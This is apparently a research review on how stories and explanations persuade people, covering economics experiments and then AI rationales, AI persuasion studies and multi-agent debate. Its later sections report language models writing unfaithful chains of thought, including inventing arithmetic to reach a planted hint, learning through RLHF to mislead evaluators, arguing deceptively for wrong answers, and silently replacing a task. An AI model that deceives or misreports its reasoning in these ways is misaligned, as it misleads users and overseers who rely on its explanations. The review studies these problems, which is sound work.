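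Stories that fitted the data better also shifted investors' beliefs more. To test whether fit was the cause, Barron and Fries varied how well the stories fitted, and investors were more likely to believe a story when its fit improved. This supports the central assumption of the fit rule, but only as a tendency, because investors sometimes chose a story that fitted slightly worse than its rival.

In one round, investors chose between the true process and a story written by an adviser. They picked the adviser's story 49% of the time. Although this is close to chance, they were probably not guessing, because in other rounds they responded to how well a story fit the data. A better explanation is probably that a story tailored to only ten years of data can easily fit them as well as the true process does.

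Advisers who faced a rival story that fit well exaggerated somewhat less and made their own stories fit better, as the theory predicts.

Barron and Fries tried to protect investors by disclosing the adviser's incentives, nudging them or giving them private information. None of these brought the average investor closer to the truth. Investors may have taken the disclosure into account and still misjudged the correction. Someone who learns that his adviser wants him to be optimistic knows in which direction to correct her forecast, but not by how much, and he still has to interpret ten years of noisy data by himself. *Narrative Persuasion 3* (Barron and Fries 2025) registers a further experiment that discloses the adviser's incentives in every round.

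### Picking one story or weighing several

The fit rule also assumes that people adopt one story and drop the rest. A Bayesian would keep all of them and give more weight to those that fit better. In Aina's election example, one voter starts out 70% sure that Bob is the rightful winner. If she adopts whichever account fits the result better, her confidence rises whatever the result. If she initially trusts the official account and the claim of rigging equally and weighs them by their fit, her confidence rises to 82% after a reported win for Bob and falls to 61% after a reported loss.

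Burkovskaya and Starkov cite laboratory evidence that many people rely entirely on the best-fitting model. These people are vulnerable to a persuader who offers two stories in advance, one for each result. People who weigh both stories are not vulnerable to this, as long as they decide how much to trust each story before they see the result.

Investors in Barron and Fries's game had no reason to prefer a cheerful story to an accurate one, so the game is a weak test of whether people favour hopeful stories. *Choosing between Causal Interpretations* (Ambuehl and Thysen, 2024) comes closer to testing this. Participants decide how much to invest without knowing how the investment, the payoff and two other variables affect one another. They receive two competing causal accounts, in plain words and as diagrams, which can imply different investments. Most of their behaviour fits three patterns: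 some people follow the account that predicts the more attractive outcome, some choose cautiously, and some check how well each account fits the data.

Some people therefore do choose stories because they offer hope, but Eliaz and Spiegler's theory assumes that everyone does. It leaves out people who hedge between two stories and people who reject a story because the data contradict it. A theory with all three types would be more complicated, and its predictions about polarization might depend on how common each type is.

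Evidence from outside the laboratory, such as the Covid-19 research in *Competing Narratives in Action*, is harder to interpret. People who hear a story usually differ in other ways from those who do not, and culture affects both what people hear and what they believe. Because of problems like these, Corazzini, Diamante and Maggian (2026), in *Are hopeful narratives more convincing?*, studied the question in the laboratory.

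### Stories that people receive and stories that they invent

A listener might accept a causal story and still not act on it. Kendall and Charles (2022), in *Causal Narratives*, tested this in a series of experiments with several different underlying processes. The stories they supplied changed participants' decisions in ways that rational theory cannot explain but a behavioural theory mostly can. This supports the broader approach that Spiegler started.

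The theory did less well when participants received several stories with contradictory recommendations. This exception matters because contradictory stories are normal in Eliaz and Spiegler's model of public opinion. The evidence that a single causal story can change what people do is stronger than the evidence that stories compete as they do in the model.

Kendall and Charles also let participants study a dataset and write advice for later participants. They came up with causal stories without being given any, and these stories misled both the people who wrote them and the people who read them. False stories can evidently start and spread without a persuader who knows they are false, although many causal theories assume that somebody supplies them.

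### Hearing the reason as well as the choice

These experiments show that a story can mislead, but not whether people would have done better seeing only what others chose. Graeber, Roth and Schesch (2026) tested this in *Explanations* with 15 finance questions. One is whether savings that earn 2.5% will buy more or less after a year of 3% inflation. Another is whether actively managed funds, whose managers pick investments, beat passive ones after fees. Every question has a correct answer, or at least one on which financial economists broadly agree.

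Graeber and colleagues conclude that explanations help truths spread, do not stop falsehoods from spreading, and improve average accuracy somewhat. In the 2024 version of the paper, they first had Americans answer the questions and record the reasoning behind each answer for a listener. This produced 6,910 usable recordings from 466 speakers, with a median length of 26 seconds. A speaker could earn a bonus only if the listener ended up with the correct answer, and listeners knew this. Speakers therefore had no reason to defend an answer they did not believe.

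In the main experiment, 1,103 listeners answered each question, learned how a randomly chosen speaker had answered it, and could then change their own answer. Chance determined whether they also heard the recording. In two other experiments, listeners either read a transcript of the recording or saw how confident the speaker was on a scale from 0 to 100.

The cases that matter are those in which speaker and listener disagreed and one of them was right:

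| What the listener received | Wrong listeners who adopted a correct speaker's answer | Correct listeners who adopted a wrong speaker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Choice only | 42.8% | 23.1% |
| Choice and stated confidence | 43.4% | 22.4% |
| Choice and written transcript | 50.9% | 22.0% |
| Choice and spoken explanation | 55.8% | 22.9% |

A spoken explanation from a correct speaker raised the chance of persuading a mistaken listener by 13 percentage points compared with the answer alone. An explanation from a wrong speaker persuaded about as many people as the answer alone and didn't help listeners notice the mistake.

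Average accuracy rose from 55.4% to 59.5% among people who saw only a choice, and from 55.2% to 62.7% among those who also heard the reason. These gains follow almost entirely from the switching rates. Listeners were wrong and met a correct speaker in 21.2% of cases, and were right and met a wrong one in 20.3%. The expected gain is therefore

0.212 · (share who switch to the truth) − 0.203 · (share who switch to the falsehood)

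This comes to 7.2 percentage points for spoken explanations and 4.4 for choices alone, close to the measured gains of 7.5 and 4.1. If listeners had switched whenever the speaker was right and never when the speaker was wrong, they would have gained 21.2 points. They achieved about a third of that with explanations and about a fifth with choices alone.

Explanations improved accuracy in 14 of the 15 tasks, and the advantage for true answers over false ones also appeared in 14. That advantage was largest, at 25.9 points, for a question about compound interest. It was slightly negative for a question about how volatility affects the value of a call option (the right to buy a share at a fixed price). Volatility makes the option worth more, because the owner gains if the price soars and can let the option lapse if the price falls, but it is tempting to argue that more risk must make it worth less.

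In the confidence experiment, correct speakers were 71.8% confident on average and wrong ones 62.4%, so confidence carried some information about who was right. Yet listeners who saw the speaker's confidence did not choose noticeably better than those who saw only the answer. Explanations must therefore have given listeners more than a measure of how sure the speaker was. Transcripts produced about 62% of the effect that recordings had on mistaken listeners, so most of the effect came from the words and the rest from the voice.

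### What makes a reason persuasive

An average effect near zero for wrong speakers could mean that listeners ignored those speakers' reasons. To check, Graeber and colleagues sorted every explanation by the best argument it contained. A *sound* argument has true premises that support the conclusion. A *fallacious* one is relevant, but has a false premise or does not support the conclusion. An *irrelevant* one has nothing to do with the question. The table gives effects as percentage-point changes in the listener's chance of adopting the speaker's answer, compared with seeing only the choice.

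| Best argument in the explanation | Share among correct speakers | Effect | Share among wrong speakers | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | +3.5 | 21.8% | −2.3 |
| Irrelevant | 17.7% | +4.5 | 22.6% | −10.1 |
| Fallacious | 10.5% | +12.1 | 51.0% | +4.6 |
| Sound | 55.8% | +18.8 | 4.7% | Too rare to judge |

(The effects of +3.5, +4.5 and −2.3 are small enough to be due to chance.)

Listeners did respond to speakers who were wrong, but the effects of two kinds of argument cancelled out. Irrelevant arguments made listeners less likely to follow the speaker. For example, one speaker favoured active funds because "actively sounds better than passively" (Graeber, Roth and Schesch, 2025, *Annotation Scheme and Survey Instructions for "Explanations"*). Fallacious arguments, which about half of the wrong speakers gave, made listeners who had the right answer more likely to abandon it.

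Some fallacies were very persuasive. In the question about funds, 57.2% of speakers with the wrong answer argued that active managers can react quickly to the market. This argument was associated with a 32-percentage-point increase in the share of correct listeners who switched to a wrong answer. The best-known argument for the correct answer, that active funds charge higher fees, was associated with a 20.7-point increase in the share of mistaken listeners who switched, and only 22.7% of correct speakers mentioned it.

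A listener who could recognise sound arguments, and adopted the speaker's answer only when she heard one, would switch to the truth in 55.8% of her chances to do so, the same rate as the real listeners. But she would switch to a falsehood in only 4.7% of cases instead of 22.9%, and her overall gain would be about 10.9 points instead of 7.2. The recordings contained enough information to expose many of the wrong answers, and listeners failed to use it. But someone who can tell that an argument about call options is sound may not need the explanation.

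Argument quality explains at most a quarter of the difference between the effects of true and false explanations. A better predictor is *richness*, Graeber and colleagues' term for how detailed, comprehensive, well organised and nuanced an explanation is. They used the language model GPT-4 to score every transcript for richness. Explanations of correct answers scored 0.76 standard deviations higher than explanations of wrong ones, and this gap accounts for about 60% of the difference in their effects.

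Each extra standard deviation in richness went with an increase of 11.4 points in the adoption of correct answers, but also of 9.5 points in the adoption of wrong ones. Richer explanations might have contained better arguments that the coders missed. To address this, Graeber and colleagues varied the richness of the wording in a further experiment, reported in the second version of the paper, also from 2026. Richer wording increased imitation even among explanations that independent readers judged to contain identical arguments.

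Neither hope nor fit predicts this, because under both rules two stories with the same content should have the same effect, however well they are phrased. The finding also conflicts with the idea that people prefer simple explanations. Barron and Fries cite related work by Hüning, Mechtenberg and Wang, in which messages with more arguments were more persuasive.

### When reasons beat choices, and when they might not

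Listeners who heard strangers' reasons, many of them bad, made better decisions than those who saw only the strangers' answers. This contradicts the general claim that hearing people's reasons is worse than seeing their choices. The reasons helped because people who knew the answer tended to explain it more fully, so listeners who followed the richer explanation were using a cue that happened to be correlated with the truth.

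A rough estimate of how much depends on that correlation assumes that richer explanations cause more imitation and that everything else stays the same. If explanations of wrong answers had been as rich as those of correct ones, about 30% of correct listeners would have switched to the wrong answer, instead of 22.9%. Hearing reasons would still have beaten seeing choices, but by about 1.3 points instead of 2.8. The advantage would have disappeared if explanations of wrong answers had been about 0.7 standard deviations richer than those of correct ones, which is roughly the size of the gap that Graeber and colleagues found in the opposite direction.

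They warn that the correlation could weaken or reverse where speakers want to persuade or have a stake in what they believe, and mention that conspiracy theories are often very rich. Two experiments they cite suggest the danger is real. Grunewald and co-authors studied beliefs that people were motivated to hold, and found that written messages about personal opinions led to more bias than seeing what others did. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy paid people to invent a news story and present it on video, and viewers could not tell that they were lying.

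This helps reconcile *Explanations* with the less encouraging experiments. Barron and Fries's advisers often gained from misleading the investor and could tailor a story to a short, noisy record. The speakers in *Explanations* gained only if the listener was right, and many of them had useful knowledge to share. But speakers can mislead without meaning to, since the participants in Kendall and Charles's experiment misled themselves as well as their readers. It probably matters more whether speakers already know something or are making up an explanation for the data in front of them.

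In *Explanations*, each listener also hears only one stranger, once, and nobody learns from the listener afterwards. In the restaurant queue, Ann's story harmed only the people behind Bob, so an experiment that measured only Bob's accuracy would miss that harm. It would also miss any benefit to later people from explanations that pass on good evidence.

Longer chains would test whether people keep passing on the reasons when they retell a story. Graeber and colleagues describe another experiment, by Graeber, Noy and Roth, in which people passed on economic information by word of mouth. More of the information about a claim's reliability was lost than of the claim itself. This makes it harder to learn from others, because listeners who don't know how reliable a claim is cannot give it the right weight.

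People can also remain influenced by a story after learning that it is false. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) gave participants in online experiments false information as either numbers or stories, and paid them for accurate beliefs. A rational reader would ignore both, but the false stories had a substantial effect on beliefs, while the false numbers had little or none. If people behave the same way outside the experiments, a correction that works on a false statistic may fail on a false explanation, even when the audience accepts that the explanation is wrong.

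## Whether AI rationales work like competing narratives

Many explanations that people now read come from AI systems. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can justify its answer afterwards or write a *chain of thought*, which is step-by-step reasoning, before answering. Either kind of rationale can contain two causal accounts, one about the world that explains why the answer is right and one about the model that explains what led it to that answer.

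Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, show how a list of causes can become a story. In their example, a model predicts that a loan applicant is a good credit risk. A standard technique scores how far each fact pushed the prediction towards bad risk: 0.13 for the size of the loan, −0.12 for the applicant's age, and small negative scores for three other facts. In the narrative version, the model "starts by looking at" the loan, the applicant's age then pulls the assessment back, and the other facts soften it further. They argue that explanations should take this form because people understand connected causes and effects more easily than a list. But the narrative adds a sequence of events that isn't in the scores, which have no order.

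### A false account of the world or of the model

In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, a persuader changes how people interpret existing data without adding new data. A rationale can likewise change how a user interprets the answer it comes with. Suppose a user is 70% sure that the answer to a question is A, and tells a model so when she asks it. The model would also be right 70% of the time if it worked independently. It answers A and gives a derivation. If it worked the answer out independently, she should now be 84.5% sure, as she would be after two independent guidebooks. If it merely repeated her suggestion, she should still be 70% sure.

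The fit rule would make her suspicious if she considered both possibilities, because a model that repeats suggestions was certain to answer A, while an independent one had only a 58% chance of agreeing with her (0.7 · 0.7 + 0.3 · 0.3). But the listener in the theory can judge only the stories she hears, and the derivation contains only the story in which the model reached its answer independently.

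She may be wrong about the model without being wrong about the question, since A may be right and the derivation valid. Either account can fail without the other:

| | The rationale describes the model's process correctly | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| The argument is sound | The model adds two numbers by carrying digits and reports this | The model partly looks the sum up but reports carrying digits |
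| The argument is unsound | The model makes a mistake, shows it, and gets a wrong answer because of it | The model takes its answer from a hint and invents arithmetic that leads there |

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of each kind in the right-hand column. In the first, researchers looked inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model relied partly on something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60, but when they asked how it got the answer, it described carrying digits. A child could safely learn from this explanation because carrying digits is a correct way to add, but it could mislead an engineer who wanted to predict which sums the model would get wrong. In the second case, a trigonometry problem came with the hint that the answer was 4. The model worked backwards from the hint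 and wrote down an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

### How often rationales misreport the model's process

Much of the evidence comes from planted hints of this kind. Researchers add an answer to the question and, when the model goes along with it, check whether its rationale mentions the hint. Barez and colleagues report that, of two models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In *Lie to Me* (2026), faithfulness varied from 39.7% to 89.9% across 12 models that anyone can download. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) notes that a model's training method predicted its score better than its size did.

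These figures may exaggerate the problem. Barez and colleagues cite a warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, and they accept that an incomplete rationale can still be informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that hint tests are also becoming less useful, because planted hints influence capable models less and less often.

Unfaithful rationales also occur without hints. A model may settle on an answer before it writes any reasoning, which *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls a pre-committed answer. One way to detect this is to put a mistake into the written reasoning. If the model still answers correctly, the reasoning did not determine the answer. Users would probably prefer a model that ignores the mistake, even though its rationale is then unfaithful.

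*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested models on tasks that required them to stay faithful to a source document. For sources classed as opposing, Anthropic's Claude argued in 65.1% of its chains of thought that the source was misinformation, then departed from it in the output. OpenAI's GPT-4o more often departed from the source after discussing only the document's structure. Claude at least disclosed why it departed from the source, but a reader who had not seen the original instruction would find its reasoning responsible and would not know that it had replaced the task with a different one.

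We can therefore safely assume that current rationales are often unfaithful, but the rate depends on the model, the task and what counts as a failure. Inventing arithmetic to reach a planted answer is much worse than failing to mention a shortcut.

### What training rewards

In most of the economic theories, storytellers choose a story for its effect on the audience. Training can select rationales in a similar way even if the AI model has no such aim, because it makes whatever earns a reward more common.

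Developers often train models to produce outputs that people rate highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that this taught models to persuade evaluators even when the answers were wrong. Rewarding correctness instead of human approval made answers correct more often, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On question answering, the explanations became less convincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

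Rewarding only correct answers does not make a model describe its own process accurately, because it can earn the full reward with an inaccurate rationale. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a 2026 finding that this kind of training lowers faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points while accuracy holds steady. But Mayne and colleagues tested one model at successive stages of training and found signs that its explanations became more faithful in the later stages.

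### Whether readers check

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether somebody earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o. Three quarters also read GPT-4o's explanation, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The experiment comes close to pure model persuasion because the explanations mostly interpreted facts already on the screen.

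People who read a neutral explanation followed the prediction more often than those who saw only the prediction, but none of the explanations made people more accurate. A further analysis suggested that much of the extra agreement came when the model was wrong, even though participants learned after every decision whether they had been right. The extremely persuasive style was less effective than the neutral one, perhaps because people found it unconvincing.

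*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern with answers to questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept both correct and incorrect answers. They also made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question.

Human explanations did better in Graeber and colleagues' experiment, where they helped true answers spread but not false ones. This may be because people who knew the answer gave richer explanations than those who did not, while a language model can write a fluent, detailed argument for any answer. No experiment described here tests this directly. The tasks also differed, since a good explanation can settle a question about compound interest but not whether a particular student will pass.

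Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, compared honest and deceptive explanations. They asked 589 Americans to rate news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then labelled each headline true or false, with or without an explanation, and participants could revise their ratings. The table shows how far wrong labels moved them:

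| Headline | Effect of a wrong label alone | Further effect of a deceptive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False, labelled true | +0.71 | +0.32 |
| True, labelled false | −1.72 | −0.72 |

The label caused most of the harm, and adding the explanation increased it by a little under half. Deceptive explanations also moved people's ratings further than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest that novelty and emotion may be responsible, as they may be for fake news. Another possibility is that people who already lean towards the truth have less room to move when the explanation is honest. Explanations that didn't logically support their conclusion had less influence, so readers did some checking. The texts came from GPT-3, which is now very old, and newer models probably make fewer obvious logical errors.

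In Liu, Salvi and colleagues' *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people earned money for correct answers to a quiz with two options per question. As they answered, they chatted with either a human persuader, who earned money for succeeding, or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Chance decided whether the persuader had to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The last column follows from the other two:

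| Persuader | Followed towards the right answer | Followed towards the wrong answer | Correct answers if half the attempts are truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 88.6% | 45.7% | 71.5% |
| Human | 85.1% | 35.4% | 74.9% |

Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders whether it argued for the right answer or the wrong one, but its advantage was about three times as large when it argued for the wrong one. At these rates, people would do better with Claude than with a human persuader only if at least three quarters of the attempts were truthful. Most people still resisted the deception, so they were not accepting whatever they read.

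### Whether facts or stories persuade

The largest experiments on AI persuasion suggest that it works somewhat differently from persuasion in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) covers 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers instructed the models to change people's opinions in conversation using one of eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to moral values.

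The most effective strategy was to give facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when the only instruction was to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of such claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the conditions they tested. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

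In the theory, storytellers persuade by reinterpreting data the audience already has, but these AI models persuaded largely by supplying what looked like new data. The audience therefore has to decide whether the claims are true as well as what they mean, and few people can check two dozen claims during a nine-minute conversation.

Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but most of the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For the most persuasive combination of methods, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in the average conversation.

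The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the persuasion. Telling a model to make up information led it to make more inaccurate claims but did not make it significantly more persuasive, and inaccurate claims did not add to persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. People responded to the amount of information whether or not it was true, much as the listeners Graeber and colleagues studied responded to the richness of an explanation.

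An AI rationale may still persuade people by offering a story that connects the facts. In *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested deceptive AI arguments on 602 people and asked another ten to think aloud as they read them. Some of the ten distrusted particular details, such as the statistics, but found the overall account plausible and changed their minds anyway. Ten people are too few to show how common this is, but if it is common, correcting individual details may not undo the effect.

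*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) found no consistent advantage for the truth when models argued for or against conspiracy theories. People rated the model that promoted a conspiracy as more informative than the one that debunked it. However, debunking produced more of the very large changes in belief, and later corrections reversed the effect of the false arguments. Debunking also had a large effect on the social media posts people wrote afterwards, while promoting a conspiracy had little effect.

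In most of these experiments, researchers told the model which conclusion to argue for. Those experiments therefore show how a persuasive AI system can affect its readers, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of an ordinary rationale from a model asked to answer correctly.

### Whether readers can tell how a rationale was made

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which parts of a chain of thought influence the rest. They deleted one sentence at a time from models' solutions to simple arithmetic problems and had the model regenerate a later sentence. They then asked 80 people with university degrees which one of four earlier sentences would change the later sentence if removed.

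People asked which earlier sentence mattered to a later one were right 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. Even when at least half of them agreed on an answer, it was right only about 40% of the time. In one problem, about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," although the one that mentions the 60 metres seems the natural choice.

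This is good evidence that people read a chain of thought as they would a person's reasoning, and that doing so is unreliable. It is weaker evidence that they misunderstand why the model reached its answer, because without the remark about going step by step, the model might have arranged its solution differently and still reached the same total.

Specialists also take rationales at face value. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent research papers that involve chains of thought. In 21.7% of them, a central claim depended on the written reasoning accurately describing how the model works. The same was true of 14 of 35 papers on medical AI.

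### Explanations that help to predict the model

Mayne and colleagues provide the best evidence on the other side. If an explanation is faithful, they reason, it should help an observer to predict what the model will do in similar cases. For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. An observer then predicts the model's answer for a patient who differs in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. The observers are other language models. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

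gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of errors removed, so a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80% is a gain of one third. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, every model's explanations improved accuracy, with gains of 11% to 37%. This would be hard to explain if rationales were stories unrelated to how the model decides.

It is less clear how much the models know about themselves. Mayne and colleagues also gave the observers explanations written by a model from a different family that had reached the same answer. These produced gains of 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations. So a model with no access to the one it was explaining could provide around nine tenths of the benefit. Mayne and colleagues take the remaining difference, which appears in all five families of models, as evidence of self-knowledge.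 But most of the benefit seems to come from a plausible account of why any model would give that answer.

They call an explanation *highly misleading* if it leads all five observers to the wrong prediction. This happened in about 7% of cases for the most capable (frontier) models and 15% for the smallest model. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

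Explanations with a failure rate of 7% are useful on average, but that rate is too high for anyone to rely on a single one. The gain also differed widely between subjects. It was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas, where a stated principle may sound most convincing. None of the tasks gave a model a clear reason to hide how it decided, so the results may not apply when a model has one.

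### Where the analogy breaks down

Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory predicts the direction of the broker's bias from his wish to sell a fund. An AI model explaining a sum may have no such incentive, in which case its errors need not favour any particular conclusion. Training on approval can still bias its rationales towards whatever evaluators find convincing. The people who deploy a model can also tell it which conclusion to argue for or restrict what it may say, whereas the broker's customers can't control his story. In the conspiracy experiments, an instruction to provide only accurate information made the model much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

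Readers can also ask an AI model further questions, whereas in most of the theories the listener receives a finished story. But this protects readers less than one might hope. Explanations made people less likely to ask follow-up questions, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with a persuasive model changed opinions 41% to 52% more than a written message did. Experience may help more, since in Liu and colleagues' quiz Claude became less persuasive over repeated questions, while the human persuaders did not.

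The biggest difference is that an AI model can be run again on a slightly different input, whereas nobody can rerun a country's last 100 quarters with different interest rates to find out whether rates drive inflation. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that looks for unexpected behaviour in models' responses to real prompts, then edits the prompts to find the cause. A full investigation costs one or two dollars.

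In one case, the model Gemma explained a short program containing the function randomNum(max, min). It wrongly stated that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, instead of 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigating system renamed max and min to a and b, so the misleading names evidently caused it. A rationale that gave a different cause would have failed this test, even if it was well written.

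Users rarely run such tests, and other ways of finding the cause are less reliable. Karvonen and colleagues tried three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled features, but none helped an AI system predict which edits would change the model's behaviour. Training models to predict how edits would change their own answers worked better, and the skill carried over to new kinds of prompt. Training them to explain their behaviour in their own words had mixed results.

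Rerunning a model tests only the explanation of what produced its answer. Renaming the parameters showed why Gemma got the range wrong, but checking the range still requires working through the arithmetic.

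## Groups of AI agents that exchange reasons or only answers

AI models now read many of the rationales that other AI models write. Developers often connect several language models as *agents*, which work on a task and pass messages to one another. In a *multi-agent debate*, each agent answers a question alone, reads the other agents' answers and reasoning, and then answers again. The majority answer becomes the group's answer. Because the developer controls exactly what each agent sees, the effects of sharing reasons and sharing only answers can be compared more cleanly in these groups than in groups of people.

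A fair test compares debate with both a vote on the agents' first answers and a second attempt that each agent makes without contact with the others. The second attempt matters because models often change their answers when they are just asked to think again.

### The same agents with and without reasons

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the comparison in the restaurant queue. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice exam questions and disagreed on 1,040. Each copy then answered the disputed questions again under three separate conditions: seeing nothing from the others, seeing only their answers, and seeing both their answers and their reasoning. The second column covers the disputed questions, and the last column counts tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

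| What agents saw before the final answer | Individual accuracy, disputed questions | Majority-vote accuracy, all questions | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers only, no second attempt | 36.9% | 76.2% | 3,500 |
| Nothing from the others | 42.2% | 77.4% | 4,469 |
| Others' answers | 44.5% | 77.2% | 4,522 |
| Others' answers and reasoning | 45.9% | 77.4% | 7,019 |

Reading reasoning made individual agents more accurate but did not make the group more accurate. The group's vote after agents read reasoning differed from its vote after they read only answers by about eight questions in 4,900. Compared with having agents reconsider alone, having them read the reasoning corrected 107 group answers and made another 107 wrong.

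This can happen because agents mostly join majorities. When the researchers set the other four agents' answers, the fifth ended up right 14% of the time if one of the four was right, 61% if two were, and 89% if three were. An agent that joins a correct majority improves its own score without changing the outcome of the vote.

Hao and colleagues also looked at agents that had kept their answer when reconsidering alone, so that any change probably came from the others. These rates adjust for how many of the others supported the agent's first answer:

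| What agents saw | Right agents that adopted a wrong answer | Wrong agents that adopted the right answer, if another agent had it |
|---|---|---|
| Others' answers | 24.4% | 33.1% |
| Others' answers and reasoning | 32.1% | 40.4% |

Reasoning raised both rates by 7 to 8 percentage points, whereas the spoken explanations in Graeber and colleagues' experiment with people raised only the rate of useful switches. The difference may again arise because models can argue fluently for any answer, but this experiment does not test that explanation.

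In 487 cases, an agent kept its answer when it saw only the other agents' answers but changed it when it saw their reasoning. The change was from right to wrong in 166 cases, from wrong to right in 146, and from one wrong answer to another in the rest. The improvement in individual accuracy therefore came mostly from agents that had already changed their answers in one of the other conditions.

### Debate, voting and second thoughts

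In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models by having three copies of each model debate. Debate was more accurate than a vote on the first answers by 1.2 percentage points for two of the models and by 0.5 points for the third, which could be chance. But all three debaters also agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 points more often than agents that reconsidered alone. When a group began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, it adopted the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time.

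Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, found no benefit from debate. They tested teams of ten copies of a small model on arithmetic word problems with awkwardly large numbers and on college-level questions in subjects such as physics, logic and accounting. They added an unusual control, in which agents read reasoning about unrelated problems.

| Test and model | Team accuracy after debate | After unrelated reasoning | After reconsidering alone | Right answers abandoned in debate | Wrong answers corrected in debate |
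|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Qwen | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% | 6.9% | 18.8% |
| Arithmetic, Ministral | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% | 70.0% | 10.7% |
| Arithmetic, Llama | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% | 10.9% | 8.0% |
| College, Qwen | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% | 12.9% | 18.9% |
| College, Ministral | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 14.8% | 17.7% |
| College, Llama | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% | 21.4% | 15.8% |

(The differences for Llama are small enough to be chance.)

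Most of Ministral's sharp drop in arithmetic accuracy seems to have come from the extra text in its input rather than from persuasion by other agents. Its accuracy fell by 17 points when it read reasoning about other problems, which could not have persuaded it of anything, and by about 11 more when the reasoning was relevant. The researchers also cut each rationale to about 140 tokens, so agents may often have read incomplete arguments.

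The share of wrong answers that Qwen agents corrected was larger than the share of right answers they abandoned, but the team still did worse than if its members had worked alone. Hao and colleagues found the same gap between individuals and groups.

There is less evidence about the effects of sharing confidence. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment, agents saw each other's stated confidence, with the most confident agent listed first. They tended to follow the majority and to favour the agent at the top of the list, although all the models were extremely overconfident. Because the top agent was also the most confident, it is unclear whether its confidence or its position attracted them. Neither this experiment nor Hao and colleagues' compares sharing answers alone with sharing answers and confidence.

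Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that accuracy could fall as a debate went on, even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. Bao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Answer Sharing*, had agents support, rebut, refine or question a particular agent's argument, which raised majority accuracy by about 3.5 points over ordinary debate. How agents read reasons evidently matters, and ordinary debate may be a poor way of using them. But ordinary debate is a fairly weak baseline, since it sometimes does worse than no contact between agents.

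### What makes an agent give up a right answer

Batra and colleagues gave agents different parts of the same message to separate the influence of an answer from that of the argument for it. When a Qwen agent saw only another agent's answer, the odds of that answer against its own rose by a factor of about 1.8. When it saw the reasoning without the final line, they rose by a factor of about 3.7. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of reasoning, because the answer is usually clear before the last line.

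The same researchers made agents answer right after reading the others' messages, before writing anything. Among agents that went on to change their answer in debate, 49% to 65% already gave the new answer at this early stage, compared with 13% to 35% of agents that changed their answer while working alone. Many agents in a debate therefore seem to settle on an answer before they write their reasons. Those reasons look like a fresh derivation to the next reader, but the writer may only have copied another agent's answer and found an argument for it.

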